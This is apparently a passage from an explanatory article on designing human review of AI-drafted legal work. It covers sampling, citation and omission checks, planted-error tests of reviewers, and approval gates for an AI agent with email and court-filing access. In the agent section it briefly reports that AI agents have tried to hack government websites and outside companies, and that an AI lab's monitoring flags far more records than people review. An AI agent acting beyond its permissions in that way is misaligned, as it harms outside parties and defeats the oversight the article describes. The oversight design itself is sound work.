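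Garfield has therefore kept its fixed checkpoint but made it very quick. In a few seconds, a solicitor can spot a wrong name or an absurd sum but can't compare a claim with the invoices behind it. The same profile describes an error that the check apparently missed. A hospitality consultant used Garfield to sue for £5,000 in unpaid fees, and the barrister she hired for the trial noticed that the system had miscalculated the interest. He otherwise found the documents, which ran to at least 150 pages, unexpectedly professional. The Law Gazette reports that she won in May 2026 and that the court also dismissed a counterclaim. The court has not published the judgment, so outsiders cannot tell how much Garfield's documents contributed.

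In Thomas (2026), *Future of law*, an article for the International Bar Association, Young now says that lawyers rarely need to adjust Garfield's work and that human review may soon add more risk than it removes. He could be right, but reviewers who missed most errors would also make few corrections. A second solicitor could find out whether this is happening by slowly checking a random sample of that work against the clients' files.

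Garfield can't rely on its opponents to find the errors either. According to the profile, debtors defended only about 1% of its roughly 700 claims. Most debtors pay or settle early, and one who pays slightly too much interest may never notice. As with default judgments in Los Angeles, someone outside the firm bears the loss from such an error.

Documents can also be accurate but lack detail. In the television programme, Garfield and a trainee each prepared a claim for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours, at a cost of £1,080 with tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know who had prepared which documents, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information. The builder said he would choose the AI, which is reasonable for a type of claim that most debtors never contest.

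English regulation leaves room for sampling. In its warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026), the SRA asks solicitors for appropriate human oversight and a proportionate approach based on risk. It is stricter about case law, where solicitors should be assured that every authority they cite to a court is genuine and relevant. Its June guidance on supervising unqualified staff also bases oversight on risk, though Taddia (2026) reports in *SRA Tells Firms To Match Oversight To Risk After Mazur* that some cases may require a solicitor to be aware of every file.

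In February 2026 the regulator authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which handles immigration questions. It divides the work by type of question instead of by sample. Software applies fixed rules to questions such as whether someone meets the criteria for a visa, and it flags questions of credibility or proportionality for a person. Thomas quotes a lawyer's concern that the software could miss an exception its rules don't cover. The exception would then not trigger a flag.

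### Stages set in advance

Utah has a more explicit plan for reducing review in medicine. In a pilot that began in 2026, an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Doctors review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

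If the doctors found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below 1.2% after the first 250 patients and below 0.24% after all 1,250. Even 0.24% could mean about one wrong renewal in 400, which would be too many if the mistakes were dangerous.

A plan like this could continue with a random weekly sample. If doctors checked 50 renewals a week for a year and found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 0.12%.

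Garfield has not published a schedule like Doctronic's. Young said he would start sampling once he was confident, so clients and the regulator cannot tell when that should be. A firm is easier to hold to its plan if it announces in advance how many documents it will check and at what error rate it would return to full review.

Progress has been slow in Utah too. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the pilot was still in its first phase after Doctronic published five months of results. The AI mostly agreed with the doctors, but the sample was small and the reviewing doctors were Doctronic's own. The state has started an independent review.

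### When sampling is defensible

A sample is informative only if the outputs are alike enough for the checked ones to represent the rest. Lawyers also need to know the total number of outputs to turn an error rate into a number of mistakes, as when three mistakes in a sample of 1,500 documents led to an estimate of 1,800 in the full set. The reviewer must be able to recognise an error. Because sampling misses some errors, those errors must be reversible or the loss they cause must be small enough to accept.

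| Work | Many similar items with a known total? | Can a reviewer recognise errors? | Can someone undo them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting documents by relevance | Yes | Usually, though reviewers often disagree | Usually, by searching again before trial |
| Privilege decisions | Yes | Usually | Partly, with a clawback order |
| Debt reminders | Yes | Yes, by checking the invoice | Usually, with a corrected letter |
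| Prescription renewals | Yes | Usually | Only if the patient has come to no harm |
| A court brief | No | Citation errors yes, omissions seldom | Seldom in full |

Document review also has the advantage that the collection stays the same and the lawyers can keep the same classifier until the job is done. A debt service runs for years, so it would have to keep sampling and return to full review after a major change in the model or the law.

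A single brief fails nearly every test for review by sample. Williams points out that it lacks the closed set of documents and the known total that document review has. A firm could still sample its briefs and learn that, say, 2% contain a serious error. That would help the firm choose a tool, but it would not show which clients have the faulty briefs, and each of those clients bears the whole loss.

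Checking a sample of the citations in the brief does not help much either. If one of 25 citations is bad, checking five at random will find it only 20% of the time. Checking all 25 is practical in most cases.

Omissions are the hardest errors to find by sampling. In document review, every relevant document the software missed is in the discarded pile, so a random sample of that pile can show roughly how many were missed. The closest equivalent for a brief is the entire legal database. If three controlling cases are missing from a brief and the database holds five million decisions, a random sample of 1,500 has less than one chance in 1,000 of including any of them.

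## How to design a checkpoint that catches errors

Checking only a sample of briefs does not protect a client whose brief contains an error the sample missed, so someone has to check every brief. A clear checkpoint specifies in advance who reviews what, when, and what they must find out. A policy that only tells lawyers to "review AI output" leaves these questions open. For example, before the firm files a motion, a named associate opens every cited case and answers whether the cited passage supports the sentence that cites it. The associate can send the motion back, the software records each answer, and the filing system rejects any motion with answers missing.

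That instruction specifies where in the workflow the review happens, who does it and what question the reviewer must answer. It also lets the reviewer reject the output, creates a record and prevents anyone from bypassing the review. Security for Legal SaaS's *Governed Writes and Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a lesson for people who build legal software, recommends enforcing all this in software that holds every AI output as a draft until a person approves it, and logs who approved which version and when. The lesson also warns that if rejecting an output takes more effort than approving it, people will approve by default. An article on LexBlog adds that reviewers need enough time, a reason to use it and a manageable number of decisions.

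A reviewer with all of this can still approve a motion without reading it. Several other measures make such token review harder, but the evidence for them is uneven and comes mostly from outside law.

### Before the reviewer reads the draft

A reviewer who works out an answer before seeing the model's can compare the two. For a limitation date, for example, the reviewer calculates the date and records it before the software shows the model's date.

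*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of having reviewers give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often than those who saw its answer at once, and they took no longer. But they agreed less often regardless of whether the AI was right, and they rarely changed their provisional answers after seeing the AI's.

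Keeping the reviewer's first answer leads to more errors when the model is better than the reviewer. In a trial with 70 doctors, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in overall scores between doctors who saw the AI's opinion first (85%) and those who saw it second (82%). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher. When the reviewer and the AI disagree, a firm should therefore have the question looked at again rather than automatically keep the reviewer's answer.

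The model can also be influenced by the reviewer's answer. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that answer influenced it anyway. A lawyer who wants an independent view from the model should leave their own conclusion out of the prompt.

A search for missing authority also works best before the reviewer has read the draft. In *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, appeals specialist Ehrlich (2026) describes how omissions arise. A lawyer asks the AI for a case that supports a proposition, confirms that it does, and stops. Contrary authority never comes up because nobody asked for it. The remedy is to research the legal question in neutral terms, then look for the other side's best case, and compare the results with the draft.

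No experiment has shown how many omissions such a search catches in legal work. It will catch fewer if the reviewer uses the same research tool as the drafter, because both searches can miss the same case. If the reviewer uses AI, Ehrlich advises starting outside the project that contains the draft, since models often fail to ignore earlier material when told to.

### What the reviewer sees and answers

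Each claim in a draft should link to the passage that supports it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared this with two alternatives in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 members of the public to judge AI answers about science articles. Thirty percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages retrieved by keyword search, and the third had an AI explanation of the answer.

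The catch rate follows from two figures they report, the share of judgments that were right (accuracy) and the share of answers that people accepted (acceptance). With 30% of answers wrong:

catch rate = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6

| Shown with the answer | Seconds per judgment | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 81% | 16% |
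| AI explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% |

The explanations halved the share of errors caught, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. A model wrote them under instructions to justify the answer, so more neutral explanations might do less harm. Passages worked about as well as the full article on simple facts but possibly less well on lists and summaries, where the evidence is spread out. A legal tool should therefore open the decision at the cited passage and let the reviewer read on.

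Reviewers need more than a bare link to the evidence, because people often don't click. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reviews research suggesting that readers make more use of evidence that opens within the page. The default judgment tool described earlier showed quotations beside its answers.

The reviewer should answer separate questions about each citation. Does the case exist? Do the quoted words appear in it? Does the passage support the sentence? A single question, such as "Is this citation correct?", lets a reviewer do an easy check and skip a harder one. Ehrlich nearly filed a brief with an invented quotation this way. The brief cited a real case three times, and the first two mentions were accurate. By the third, which included the invented quotation, Ehrlich had come to think of the case as verified. Reviewers should therefore record answers for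 every sentence that relies on a case, not once per case.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) offers indirect support for asking reviewers specific questions. It reports that two AI models reviewing scientific manuscripts found 12.1% of known errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when the prompt told them to verify. People may respond differently, and even 22.2% is a poor detection rate.

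The checkpoint should include a separate question about omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. According to *One note in three* (2026), omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in four audits of AI-written medical notes. A legal reviewer should have to list the authorities that the independent search found and explain why the draft omits any of them.

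Many approval systems ask for a reason only when the reviewer refuses, which makes approval easier. Requiring a reason for approval too removes that advantage, but a reviewer can still type "checked" every time. The form should therefore ask for something the reviewer has to find in the source, such as the words in the court's decision that support the claim. Because a reviewer could paste in the AI's own quotation, the software should accept only text copied from the decision itself. This measure is based on reasoning about incentives rather than a direct test.

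### Time, volume and second reviewers

Reviewers can catch only the errors they have time to look for. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer caught a third of the planted errors when it could make one lookup per draft and all of them when it could make nine. If a citation takes six minutes to check, a motion with 25 citations takes two and a half hours. If a firm gives one associate five such motions to check in an eight-hour day, more than a third of the citations will go unchecked.

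A minimum review time is a weaker protection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews experiments in which people searched images for rare targets. A forced delay reduced hasty mistakes in easy searches, but longer viewing did not reduce misses in hard ones. A reviewer can also leave a document open and do something else. Review times are more useful as a warning sign. Someone who approves 200 outputs in 15 minutes, or one every 4.5 seconds, can't have opened the sources.

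A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. Chen and Howe cite evidence that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. If the first reviewer catches 70% of errors and the second catches only 30% of the rest, 21% get through. Litvak's AI reviewers, which caught only partly overlapping sets of errors, did much better together than alone. Lawyers can aim for the same effect by having one reviewer check the draft against its sources and the other look for omissions. Each should record an answer before seeing the other's, or both may become less careful.

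### After the last machine edit

Approval should apply to one exact version of a document. If the text later changes, the software should withdraw approval of the changed passages until a person checks them again. This rule would have exposed the changes that ChatGPT made to the Connecticut brief after counsel finished the research.

A model revising a document can alter facts as well as citations, changing a date, a sum or a party's role without flagging the change. Ehrlich warns of this as "factual drift". A reviewer can catch it by comparing the new draft with the last approved one, but not by reading the new draft alone. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes a writing tool, InkSync, that highlights apparently new information in AI-written text and prompts the user to verify it.

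Comparing drafts fails when the model rewrites so much that nearly every line has changed. The reviewer then has to repeat the full check, or reject the rewrite and ask for smaller edits. The firm also needs a deadline for changes that leaves the signing lawyer enough time to refuse to sign.

### Measuring the reviewer with planted errors

None of these measures guarantees a good catch rate, so the firm has to measure it. It can plant known errors in work that someone has already verified, pass that work to reviewers in the normal way, and count how many of the errors they find. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Many countries require these systems, partly to identify screeners who miss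 too much.

Suppose a firm plants 40 errors and its reviewers catch 28. The catch rate is 28 ÷ 40 = 70%, with a 95% range of about 55% to 82%. If the AI tool errs in 5% of outputs, the share still wrong after review is:

5% × (1 − 70%) = 1.5%

Given the range for the catch rate, the true figure could be from 0.9% to 2.3%. With 400 planted errors and the same observed catch rate, the range for the catch rate would narrow to about 65% to 74%.

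An average catch rate can hide a serious weakness in catching one kind of error. The 28 catches might be all ten invented cases, nine of ten misquotations, seven of ten misstated holdings and two of ten omissions. If the tool's real errors were all omissions, 4% of outputs would still be wrong after review, not 1.5%. Gan and Gan (2026) stress in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that such a test measures only the kinds of error that someone planted. To test for omissions, the firm can delete the controlling case from a finished brief.

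The firm must also count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Gan and Gan use a standard measure of how well someone tells good work from bad:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct items flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and flags 5% of correct items scores 2.17. A second reviewer who catches 85% but flags 20% scores 1.88, so this reviewer catches more errors by flagging more readily, not through better judgment. A firm might still prefer the second reviewer if a lookup settles each false alarm in three minutes. With 100 wrong and 100 correct items, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.25, so the gap between the two could be due to chance.

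Planted errors can also make reviewers look better than they are. Chen and Howe cite an experiment with simulated baggage in which people missed targets four times as often when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. A firm that plants errors in one citation in ten needs only 400 citations, or 16 motions, to plant 40 errors, but its reviewers will probably be more alert than in ordinary work. Planting errors in one citation in 50 takes 80 motions but gives a more realistic result.

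It is less clear that planting errors makes reviewers better. Chen and Howe tested this with volunteers searching images for simulated tumours, adding images that raised the share containing a tumour from 4% to 44%. The volunteers found more of the tumours but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with a tumour from those without stayed about the same.

The firm should also base planted errors on ones its own tools have made, because reviewers may spot an invented citation that looks odd, as with the made-up law-report series in the citation-checker tests. It should run some tests with the checking software switched off to see how well reviewers find errors without it. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI detected growths at a rate of 28.4% before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterward, although other changes could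 explain part of the fall.

A planted error that reached a court would be a disaster of the firm's own making. These safeguards make that very unlikely:

- The software plants errors only in a separate copy, which the filing system can never accept.
- Someone other than the reviewer keeps a list of every planted error.
- The reviewer learns of the planted errors as soon as they have recorded a decision.
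- A lawyer transfers the reviewer's genuine corrections to the clean version one at a time.
- Before filing, the software searches the final document for every error on the list and checks that no deleted authority is still missing.

The safest material for a test is a closed case, but reviewers may recognise it as a test. Whatever material it uses, the firm should tell reviewers that it runs tests but not when, and give test copies only to people who are allowed to see the client's file.

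### Using confidence to set order and depth

Even when a person reviews every output, the reviewer can use model confidence to decide where to start and where to spend the most time. Security for Legal SaaS recommends a faster review for high-confidence outputs and a more thorough one for the rest, with no output skipping review.

A reviewer might have to check a motion with 25 citations. A standard check means reading the cited passage and takes four minutes, while a deep check means reading the whole decision and takes ten. The reviewer gives the deep check to the five citations with the lowest confidence and to three others chosen at random, and the standard check to the rest. This takes 148 minutes, compared with 250 for deep checks of all 25. The random three show whether high-confidence citations contain fewer errors.

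They also make the system harder to exploit. *Queue & AI* points out that in litigation, opponents may place problems where they expect little scrutiny. An opponent who knows that a firm skims contract clauses its model scores as safe can draft a harmful clause to look routine.

Modest evidence suggests that ranking doubtful passages helps reviewers. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns such passages into an ordered list of things to inspect, with reasons and possible responses. In a test with 18 people who had limited time, the tool made checking more efficient than confidence marks alone did.

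Showing the scores can backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people AI answers to medical questions, half of them wrong. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI more, and scoring each step of its reasoning made them check fewer outside sources. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may likewise assume someone has verified unhighlighted text. The software should therefore order the citations by score but hide the scores, and mark every citation as unchecked until a person has checked it.

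### An AI-drafted motion from research to filing

Suppose a company wants a court to dismiss a contract claim because the other side sued too late. An AI tool does the research and writes the motion. The firm assigns a named person to each role in the table.

| Checkpoint | Reviewer | Question | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before drafting | Research associate | Which authorities must the motion deal with, including those against us? | Search terms, database, date and list of cases |
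| Citations | Associate who did not prompt the AI | Does each case exist and remain good law, is each quotation exact, and does the passage support the sentence? | Separate answers, with the supporting words |
| Facts | Paralegal | Does each statement match a document in the file? | Document and page for each fact |
| Argument and omissions | Supervising partner | Does the motion deal with every case on the search list, and does it concede anything it shouldn't? | Reason for each case left out |
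| Final version | Signing lawyer | What has changed since the earlier checks, and has someone rechecked it? | Comparison of versions and final approval |
| Filing | Signing lawyer | Is this the approved file, for the right court and case? | Login, time and court receipt |

The research associate finds a decision holding that a written promise to pay restarts the time limit. The AI's draft omits the decision, and the partner sends the motion back because the defendant had promised by email to pay. During the citation check, software flags a quotation that does not appear in the cited case. The sentence is a fair paraphrase, so the associate removes the quotation marks.

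The motion is then 300 words too long, and the AI shortens it. A comparison of the two versions shows that the AI changed "admitted part of the debt" to "admitted the debt". The signing lawyer restores the original wording, has the associate recheck two citations in the shortened paragraphs, and files the approved version.

A lawyer who works alone has no second person to check the work, but can still search before reading the draft, leave the citation check until the next day, and use software to compare the quotations and versions.

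### An agent that can send and file documents

An AI agent with access to email and a court's filing system can act before anyone reads what it has written. A person therefore has to approve the action first, and the agent should be unable to act without that approval. A written instruction to wait is not enough. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that AI agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

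The agent's account should let it read the case file and save drafts but not send or file anything. A separate program holds the passwords and acts only on a valid approval. Each approval covers one exact message or document, its attachments and its recipients. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls limits at this point "action control" and distinguishes them from control over what data a system can read.

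Suppose the other side emails to ask for two more weeks to answer the motion. The agent drafts a reply agreeing and a joint request to the court.

| Checkpoint | Reviewer | Question | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the agent | Supervising partner | What may the agent propose in this case, and to whom? | List of permissions, with an end date |
| Agreeing to the delay | Lawyer in charge of the case | Does the delay harm the client, and has the client agreed where necessary? | Decision, reason and any client instructions |
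| Sending the reply | Lawyer in charge of the case | Are the recipient, attachments and promises right, and does the reply disclose anything confidential? | Exact message and approval |
| Filing the request | Signing lawyer | Are the facts, dates, court and case number right? | Approved version and login |
| After filing | Paralegal | Did the court receive the approved document? | Court receipt matched to the approval |

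The lawyer decides whether to agree before reviewing the wording of the reply, because a polished draft can make the decision seem already made. Each approval expires at the end of the day or when a new document arrives in the case. Otherwise the agent could send a message that was sensible in the morning but harmful after an afternoon ruling.

No lawyer can read everything an agent does. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitoring software at Anthropic flags about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. A law firm should concentrate its review on the few steps that affect someone outside the firm and keep a log of the rest, so that a reviewer can trace a bad email back to the document that caused it.

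### The cost of all this

The motion's citation check takes 148 minutes at the depth described above. If the search takes 90 minutes and the remaining checks take 105, the total is 5.7 hours, or about $1,700 at $300 an hour. If a missed error costs $500,000 and the reviewers catch 70% of errors, the checks pay for themselves when more than about one motion in 200 contains a serious error. Careful lawyers would do much of this work even without AI.

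The same routine would be excessive for a list of possible deposition questions, which a lawyer can read and edit. For an internal case summary, the lawyer can check only the source passages for the points they plan to use, and the firm can audit a sample of the rest. For routine scheduling emails, a lawyer can approve the template once and then confirm only the date and recipient. Lawyers may later copy lightly checked work into a filing, so the software should label such work "not checked for filing" and keep that label on any copied text.

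A firm can plant errors to measure how many each check catches and decide which checks to drop. Suppose 1.5% of outputs are still wrong after one review, each error that gets through costs $10,000, and a second review costs $100. A second reviewer who catches 70% of the remaining errors saves an average of $105 per output, just over the cost of the review. One who catches 30% saves $45, so the money would be better spent elsewhere.

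Lawyers can also ask the AI for shorter drafts. If a motion cites five cases for an undisputed rule, cutting four of them saves at least 16 minutes of checking and gives the judge less to read.
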